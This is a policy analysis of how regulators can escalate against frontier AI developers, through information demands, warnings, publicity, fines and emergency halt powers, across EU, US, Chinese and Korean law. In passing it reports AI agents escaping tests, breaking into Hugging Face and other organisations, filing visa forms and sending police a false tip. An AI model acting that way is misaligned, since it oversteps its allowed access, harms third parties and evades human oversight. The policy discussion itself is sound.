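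A company that does not cure a violation within the 60-day cure period faces fines under section 552.105. They run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not have cured, and from $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. A court can also issue an injunction. The attorney general cannot seek a fine over a system the company has not deployed, and a company that finds the problem through its own testing may have a defense. Under section 552.106, a state agency that has licensed the company for some other purpose may suspend or revoke that license, but only after a court finding and on the attorney general's recommendation. An AI developer may well hold no such license. The cure period suits an incomplete document or a careless policy, but it would be a poor response to a dangerous model already in public use.

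### South Korea and China

Unlike most such laws, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires the regulator to order a developer to fix a safety violation before fining it. Article 32 requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. If the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents, inspect the premises and then order the company to stop or correct the violation. Breaching Article 32 carries no fine by itself, but under Article 43 a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company can comment before the ministry fines it and can object afterwards, which sends the case to a court. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

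The order to stop could be severe, but the penalty for ignoring it is trivial for any frontier developer. Foreign developers have little reason to obey it beyond protecting their reputation and continuing to do business in South Korea.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a provider, which must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Under Article 21, the authorities first apply existing statutes to violations, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those statutes don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

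The Measures set no fines, so under Article 21 a developer that misses a deadline could face suspension without first being fined. Fines come from the other statutes. The personal information law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, and the authorities can also have the company's business license revoked. China's general law on administrative penalties gives a company the right to respond to a proposed penalty and, for heavier ones, to request a hearing.

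### The FRONTIER Act

No U.S. federal law sets out a comparable sequence. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It had three more sponsors from both parties and was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill contains two sets of powers with very different tests.

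Ordinary enforcement depends on duties similar to those in state laws. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. Most other violations would cost up to $1 million each, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a new one (sections 4(j) and 5(p)). The US attorney general would have to sue for these penalties and could also ask the court for an injunction. State attorneys general who opted in could do the same, but a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

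If the hypothetical developer had promised tests in its framework and then kept the untested model on sale for 60 days, it could owe up to $60 million. A judge could also issue an injunction requiring it to run the tests. The injunction is the most useful intermediate step in the bill because it addresses the breach itself and requires no proof of an emergency.

The bill covers inadequate safeguards less completely. The largest developers would have to hire an assessor licensed under the bill to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. If the assessor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would have another 7 to give an opinion on it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. Section 5 of the US House of Representatives text lists penalties for missing these steps or for lying, but none for rejecting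 the recommended fix. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer only to the assessors, so a developer could perhaps meet every deadline without changing its safeguards.

Section 8's emergency powers would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful oversight, or a model that evades human control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the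 word to the risk, not the harm. A secretary could therefore argue that a model that already poses such a risk qualifies, even if the disaster might be years away.

An emergency order would go through these stages:

1. **Notice.** The secretary tells the developer about the problem and gives it a chance to fix it and respond, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. **Provisional order.** This takes effect at once on a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most.
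3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. The government bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order, although a hearing officer chosen by the secretary may preside.
4. **Final order.** This requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a fresh finding each time.
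5. **Court review.** The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but filing suit does not suspend the order.

The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and would have to lift any order once the developer met the order's stated conditions. Anyone who broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Individuals who did so willfully, including executives, could go to prison for up to ten years.

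The secretary could also limit an order to certain users, uses or channels of access, or apply it only if the developer lacked particular safeguards. But even the mildest order under section 8 requires the same finding as a complete shutdown, and nothing else in the bill lets the Commerce Department restrict a model. If a model were worrying but did not pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would have only fines and an injunction over paperwork, audits and the developer's own framework.

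Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. An order as long as the government's 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence. The bill tries to prevent a repeat of that suspension by making section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as the export controls invoked in June.

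### Two other federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it in July. Companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems and would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, after which the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

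Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As written, the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to that break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* set out a more gradual scheme. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on AI training in the past year. The government would set minimum safety standards and examine each developer's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. It would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The state laws lack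 this second judgment, which the government would always make itself.

Several steps would come before a halt. A reported incident or a whistleblower's complaint could lead to a special examination, and the findings could tighten a developer's reporting duties. Developers would face penalties for failing to meet the standards, making knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. ARI does not specify the size of the penalties. Each developer's framework would also have to state the conditions for stopping development or release. If the developer and the examiner disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they settled the matter. This is a severe consequence for a dispute, and it would give even an examiner with a weak case a great deal of power.

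A separate emergency power would let designated senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall the model. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

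Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer may wait more than six weeks for a court to hear its case, with its model switched off. ARI's blueprint instead gives officials three days to assemble a case about a system they may barely understand, which could deter them from acting on a real danger that is hard to prove. ARI's version still protects better against political misuse, because a judge sees the evidence early, but its value depends on the length of the fixed period, which ARI leaves open.

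### How the laws compare

| Law or proposal | Who enforces it | Steps before stopping a model | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Information demand, evaluation, binding commitments, requested changes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall, with a fine for refusal |
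| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | State attorneys general | Published frameworks, incident reports, civil suits; audits in Illinois from 2028 | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Texas AI governance act | State attorney general | Information demand, 60-day cure period, civil suit | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day | Court injunction |
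| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Investigation, order to correct | 30 million won | Order to stop the violation |
| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Inspection, warning, public criticism, order to correct | Other statutes set the amount | Suspension of the service |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of commerce; US and state attorneys general | Registration, audits, extra assessments, civil suits, injunctions | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Provisional order of up to 45 days; final orders of 90 days, renewable |
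| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | Incident reports | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | Slowdown or shutdown order |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator and the courts | Continuous and special examinations, tighter reporting duties, penalties | No amount proposed | Order of 72 hours, longer if a court agrees |

The three state frontier laws impose nothing harsher than fines, so a developer could break them repeatedly and keep its model on sale. The Kill Switch Act has the most abrupt escalation, from a daily fine to a shutdown, although a slowdown order might soften it. The FRONTIER Act offers injunctions in between, but any restriction on the model itself depends on the emergency test. China's Measures go from a correction order to a suspension and leave fines to other laws. South Korea's act has the right intermediate order but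 very weak means of enforcing it. Texas grades its fines carefully, but a frontier developer would barely notice them.

Only the EU combines intermediate measures, fines proportionate to a company's size, and an eventual request for withdrawal in one enacted law. The Commission has held these powers for just four months. ARI's blueprint would also include intermediate measures, but it is a 15-page policy document, and Congress would have to set the penalties.

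### The case for and against a federal sequence

The best argument for federal powers is that no American law provides an orderly way to stop a dangerous model. A state may be poorly placed to create one, because the model would also be in use in every other state and the harm might occur anywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who wants states to keep regulating AI, partly agrees. He told a December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep issues such as fraud and children's safety online (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

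Federal rules could also protect developers. ARI argues that the June restrictions amounted to licensing without a law, and that the administration still regularly blocks releases using criteria it has not specified. A statute with a written test, deadlines and a way to challenge decisions in court would give companies more certainty.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national standard because he says conflicting state rules burden companies, especially smaller ones. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also covers every kind of state AI law, whereas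 frontier developers face three closely related statutes with the same compute threshold. The smaller businesses that Schruers worries about do not train frontier models.

Opponents object mainly to what a federal law might displace. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, in a favorable commentary, says this would take precedence over new state laws. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If a court agreed with the sponsors, the bill would override all three laws. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties, and the federal penalty, which accrues daily, would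 soon exceed any penalty in California or New York. But states could not add duties of their own when a new risk appeared. Fiefia opposed even a three-year freeze on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

Section 8 also creates a danger by concentrating power in one office. The secretary of commerce must consult the Under Secretary but needs no one's agreement to issue an emergency order, and no one else could issue one if the secretary refused. A secretary close to the industry could leave the strongest sanction unused, while one with a grudge could shut down a company's model for weeks before a court considered the merits. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, which makes abuse easier to notice but does little about inaction.

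State powers are also at risk. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker, notice-based law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The choice may therefore be between a federal law that overrides some state rules and leaving those rules for federal lawyers to challenge one at a time.

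Congress could create a federal emergency power without abolishing state fines, and the newer proposals treat the two questions separately. Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes by the start of December. Lau and colleagues describe plans for broader incident reporting and for audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. ARI would let compliance with federal rules satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

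Trahan's revised bill seems the best compromise, since it would add a power to halt a model while keeping the existing fines. Someone would have to decide which of two rules protects the public more, for example when state law requires faster incident reports and the federal act requires more detailed ones. Her outline does not specify who would decide, and the bill's full text has not been published.

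## Information demands, warnings and public censure

Suppose a former employee tells the regulator that the hypothetical developer released its new model without the required safety tests. The regulator cannot yet prove this, and most of the evidence is in the company's records, so the regulator starts by asking the company for information. If the answers confirm the allegation, the regulator has several options before it considers a fine. It can send a warning, agree on a correction plan with the company or publish its findings.

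### What each opening step compels

A regulator can send an information demand without first proving a breach, and the demand can also require people to testify. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, cannot fine a company for refusing its version, the civil investigative demand. The FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it defies that order. A company that objects can also petition the agency to narrow or drop the demand.

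In a warning letter, a regulator tells a company what it thinks is wrong and usually asks for a reply by a certain date, but the letter does not compel the company to act. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, normally gives companies 15 working days to reply and publishes the letters. Ignoring a warning brings no immediate penalty, but it starts the record that will be used if the regulator escalates.

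In an agreed correction plan, the company proposes a fix and the regulator accepts it with deadlines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records such commitments in "confirmatory action letters". The letter is not an order, but the agency can issue an order if the plant operator does not keep its commitments. Such plans suit AI because the developer's engineers know best how to fix their own testing. But the company's promises can be vague, so a good plan for the hypothetical developer would name the tests, the date and the outsider who will check the results.

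A published finding doesn't force a developer to do anything either. It works, if at all, through how customers, investors, employees and politicians respond to it. Of the AI laws in force covered in the previous section, only China's lists public criticism as a sanction. Under the others, publicity is a by-product of a lawsuit or a fine.

### The European Commission's requests

The Commission began with informal talks before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to The Financial Express, officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked into other organizations during tests.

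The Commission then sent binding requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said that about 10 makers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, while about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked the first group how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and what access they give outside testers. It also sent them guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

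On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received them (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The same day, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control.

The Commission then moved from general questions to the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited but not verified in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to October, but Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that specific questions went to both companies on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know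 how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which took place in Europe. She said the companies did report incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) dates the companies' replies to 24 November, though no other outlet seems to have reported that date.

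On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding of fault, and the Commission had not sanctioned either company by then.

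Virkkunen says that enforcement always begins with information requests, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. It is less certain whether the Commission will go further. Proceedings usually take months or years, a ban from the European market is not under discussion, and an EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement (ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*). According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety earlier in the year. The safety staff now have to read answers from about 10 of the world's richest technology companies.

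A smaller episode is a better test of the Commission's resolve. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file the incident report the AI Act requires. The Commission could not yet issue fines in May, but warning letters exist for clear, minor breaches like a missing report, and a public warning would have shown every other developer that the Commission meant to enforce the deadline.

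### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the break-ins. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

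The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce their risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico described a narrower scope, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he thinks happened with Hugging Face.

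The narrow answer may be easier to defend in court. But if the duty to assess risks begins only when the model escapes, the developer had no duty to prevent the escape, and the Commission could punish only what happened afterwards, such as a late report or a failure to fix the problem. The broad answer avoids this and is supported by Article 55, which requires developers to address risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. People close to the case told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that theory conflicts with the exemption.

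The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", defined as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception may not help the Commission when a model breaks out of a simulated network, because the breakout does not clearly fit that definition.

The Commission's case is strongest when the company tested a model that was already on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before release, and weakest when nobody outside the company could use the model. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. The hypothetical developer could not use this defense because it released its model.

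The available remedies also fit a test incident badly. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has little effect if the model was never for sale in the EU. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He would rather have the Commission check whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the commitments they made by signing the EU's code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also suggests clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

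An information demand is useful in this kind of dispute because the Commission can gather the facts before the law is settled. A company that refused to answer in order to contest the Act's reach would risk a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover if it lost.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has no AI safety statute to enforce. On 30 September it disclosed an inquiry that it described as industry-wide, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyze incidents (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). It asked for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

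On 26 October the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, but it did not say whether these included OpenAI executives. Infobae reported that the agency had not set a public date for the testimony or announced formal action against either company.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the inquiry may be heading toward a deception case. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the FTC has to show substantial injury to consumers. Agents that filled in visa forms on a State Department website, and the Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, caused trouble mostly for public officials. To prove deception, the FTC would only need to show that a company had told customers its products were safer than it knew them to be. The inquiry could therefore end in a case about advertising, without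 deciding whether the tests were safe.

The demands burden companies before regulators make any finding. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on the day the FTC confirmed the testimony demand, and it told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence that the inquiry will change anything.

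If the FTC demands METR's notes, developers' lawyers may advise them to show outside investigators less, and the agency would then lose one of its better sources. The FTC could easily give a written assurance that it wants the facts and is not pursuing the evaluators.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. A company that later faces a charge could quote this to suggest that he had made up his mind before the documents arrived.

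### An instruction with no penalty attached

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, was to tell AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models and correct it immediately (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The group's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

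The instruction included no penalty. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defense official and one of the group's leaders, is to build the system companies will use to report breaches.

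Companies probably still cannot ignore the group, given the June suspension of Anthropic's models and the demands Ferguson's agency has already sent. Ayres and Braithwaite thought some uncertainty about which sanction comes next helps a regulator, but here a company cannot find out which incidents count, how fast it must report them or where it could appeal. It may report everything, which would make the useful reports harder to find, or do whatever it thinks will please the officials in charge.

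The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, but its founding memorandum focuses on foreign states, criminal organizations and fraud (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). A developer that lost control of a model in a test does not fit easily into any of these categories.

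The newest step resembles an agreed correction plan. After meeting government officials, the companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 4 December 2026) reports that an independent committee that will review compliance is to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates improve on the original accord, which was vague about timing, but no agency can punish a company that misses them. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A judge hearing a negligence suit might therefore enforce the accord indirectly, years later.

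### What publicity costs a company

The best evidence that publicity changes behavior comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Ayres and Braithwaite criticized for its tiny fines. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases, aimed at local newspapers and the trade press, about workplaces whose penalties reached a cutoff, typically $40,000. Workplaces fined just under the cutoff were much like those fined just over it, except that only the latter made the news. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, uses this similarity to compare what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each group.

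After an OSHA press release about dangerous conditions at one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations, and injuries fell as well. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. He thinks employers mainly feared that their own workers might complain, leave or bargain harder after reading about dangerous conditions nearby.

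Shareholders can react strongly too. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties imposed by the UK's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange. Both bodies announced a case only when they imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine together. The study measured the fall in each company's share price beyond what the wider market would explain, then subtracted the fine and any compensation. The remaining loss, to reputation, averaged almost nine times the fine.

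The reputational losses in that average came only from companies that had wronged people who dealt with them, such as customers and investors. When the victims were third parties, the announcement, if anything, raised the share price slightly, perhaps because investors were relieved that the penalty was so small.

Publicity may therefore do little to restrain frontier developers, because the harms that justify special rules for them, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, would fall mostly on third parties. In 2026 the victims were Hugging Face, the three organizations that Anthropic's model entered, and government offices. If the British pattern holds, a finding that the hypothetical developer skipped its tests for weapons risks would barely change its value, while a finding that it leaked customers' files would reduce its value much more. Even if the developer lost nine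 times the fine in value, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would lead to a loss of $9 million, about four hours of its revenue.

The British evidence does not apply perfectly to AI developers because it concerns financial misconduct by listed companies. An agent's escape from a test shows customers that the product is defective, whereas a bank's breach of a rule at a stranger's expense does not. A company that runs the same agent on its own network has reason to wonder what it might do there. A regulator that wants its finding to affect the developer should therefore explain what the failure means for customers, provided that it has real implications for them.

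Johnson's result offers more hope, since AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. But the effect he found came from thousands of employers learning that the agency might expose them next. The few frontier developers already follow one another's troubles closely, so an official finding adds something only when it contains facts the press did not have. The Commission learns of some incidents from the newspapers, so its findings may not contain such facts.

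### Censure of AI developers so far

Advocates and politicians have done most of the public shaming of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades companies. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. In the December edition, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while Anthropic stayed at a C+.

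xAI published a risk management framework a month after the July edition, but the grades may not have been the cause. xAI had already promised a finished framework and missed its own May deadline, for which another advocacy group, The Midas Project, had publicly criticized it. The EU's code of practice added to the pressure. Ratings probably help most in getting companies to publish documents, because a missing document is easy to notice and easy to supply. Outsiders can learn little from ratings about whether anyone inside the company follows those documents.

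Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and took more than a month to publish details of its safety testing. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report the same month. California had by then passed a law that would soon require such reports, so the letter may have contributed only a little to the faster publication.

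The Midas Project went further in February 2026 and alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high risk for cyberattacks but released it without certain safeguards against a model evading human control. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring those safeguards. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and was meant to require them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. No official body settled which reading was right, so readers had to choose between the company's and its critic's. The easiest remedy for OpenAI was to write a clearer and perhaps weaker promise.

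Publicity worked much faster on OpenAI in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce those terms. It had wronged its own current and former staff, whose opinion affected its ability to hire. This fits Johnson's explanation well, although it is a single case.

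### When censure fails

Public censure of one developer works best if customers can switch to another with a clean record, but they often have no better option. Switching models is expensive, and competitors have their own problems. Google admitted in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, and Virkkunen has named Meta among the developers with incidents.

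Anthropic's figures show no clear sign that customers left in large numbers after it disclosed its break-ins in July. More than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the past year, almost twice the number in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The disclosure came between the two counts, but some of the money came in before July, and the number might have grown faster without the bad news.

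A company can also attack the critic. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including The Midas Project, for information about their funding and any ties to Musk. The Midas Project denied that Musk funded it. When Reuters asked xAI about the December safety index, it received what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies."

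Official findings should be harder to dismiss, but a US administration that barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February will struggle to persuade people that a finding against the company in December rests only on evidence. Anthropic has already told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. The European Commission also has a credibility problem, because President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws to target American firms. Either regulator would be more believable if it published its evidence and the company's reply alongside its conclusion, and asked every developer the same questions. The Commission made a reasonable start on the last of these in August, when it sent information requests to American, European and Chinese companies.

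## Fining the company or sanctioning its executives

How much public censure hurts a developer depends on how its customers, investors and staff react, but a fine takes a definite sum regardless. However, shareholders pay the fine, while a few executives decide whether to skip a safety test, so regulators in banking and consumer protection have also tried to punish executives. Neither approach has worked as well as the headline figures would lead one to expect.

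### How a fine is set

The simplest limit on a fine is a fixed maximum, such as California's $1 million per violation. Everyone can see it in advance, but it doesn't grow with the company as a cap tied to turnover, like the EU's 3 percent, does. A daily penalty increases the total until the company ends the breach. Disgorgement takes away the profits a company made by breaking the law, and some statutes allow a fine on top.

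Within the limit, the regulator or court usually considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, whether the company had broken the rules before and what it did to repair the damage. The hypothetical developer might receive a lower fine if it had reported the missing tests itself, and would probably receive a higher one if it had told the regulator that it ran them. Lawyers will also argue over whether five skipped tests count as one violation or five.

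The table shows the main maximum penalties as shares of the hypothetical developer's revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day.

| Law or bill | Maximum | Share of the developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | 0.0001% of a year |
| Texas AI governance act | $200,000 per violation | 0.001% of a year |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% of a year |
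| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% of a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | 3% of a year, or 11 days |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | $1.4 billion | 7% of a year, or almost 26 days |
| FRONTIER Act, most violations | $1 million a day | 1.8% of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most violations | $2 million a day | 3.7% of each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 18% of each day |
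| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 37% of each day |

Fixed daily penalties are much heavier for small developers relative to revenue. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier would start at $50 million in revenue for a company that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A company at that threshold would take in about $137,000 a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would be about seven times its revenue and roughly equal to its average daily spending on AI.

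The EU's 3 percent cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so a developer whose revenue has since tripled risks only 1 percent of what it now earns. If the regulator counts the turnover of a whole corporate group, Google or Meta could face a far larger fine for the same breach than a company that sells only AI. The larger fine is defensible as a way to deter a rich company, but its size would have little to do with the profit from the breach.

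### When a fine is worth paying

A fine does not deter a company that expects to gain more from the breach than it expects to lose. In the earlier example, the developer gained $300 million by launching early and had a 30 percent chance of being caught. Disgorgement alone would not deter it, because it would keep the money seven times out of ten and come out $210 million ahead on average. To take the gain away, the regulator would also have to work out what the company would have earned by launching a month later, and the company's economists would dispute the figure.

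A company facing a daily penalty compares it with what the breach earns each day. If the untested model brings in $10 million a day more profit than the old one, the ordinary FRONTIER Act penalty of $1 million a day leaves the developer $9 million better off for every day it delays the tests. That penalty would take 600 days to reach the EU's maximum. Even a penalty of $10 million a day might not be enough to enforce an emergency order against a flagship model that earned half the company's revenue, or about $27 million a day. The prison terms in the bill may therefore matter more than the fine.

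Investors can change this calculation in either direction. A developer that relies on outside capital pays its fines with investors' money, and they may regard $600 million as a modest cost of keeping up with competitors. They are likely to worry more if the case threatens the product. If a developer is worth $400 billion and a pending investigation lowers that by 2 percent, its owners lose $8 billion, more than 13 times the largest EU fine for skipping the tests. Business customers could have a similar effect if their contracts let them leave after a serious violation, though few will leave if the competing models are worse.

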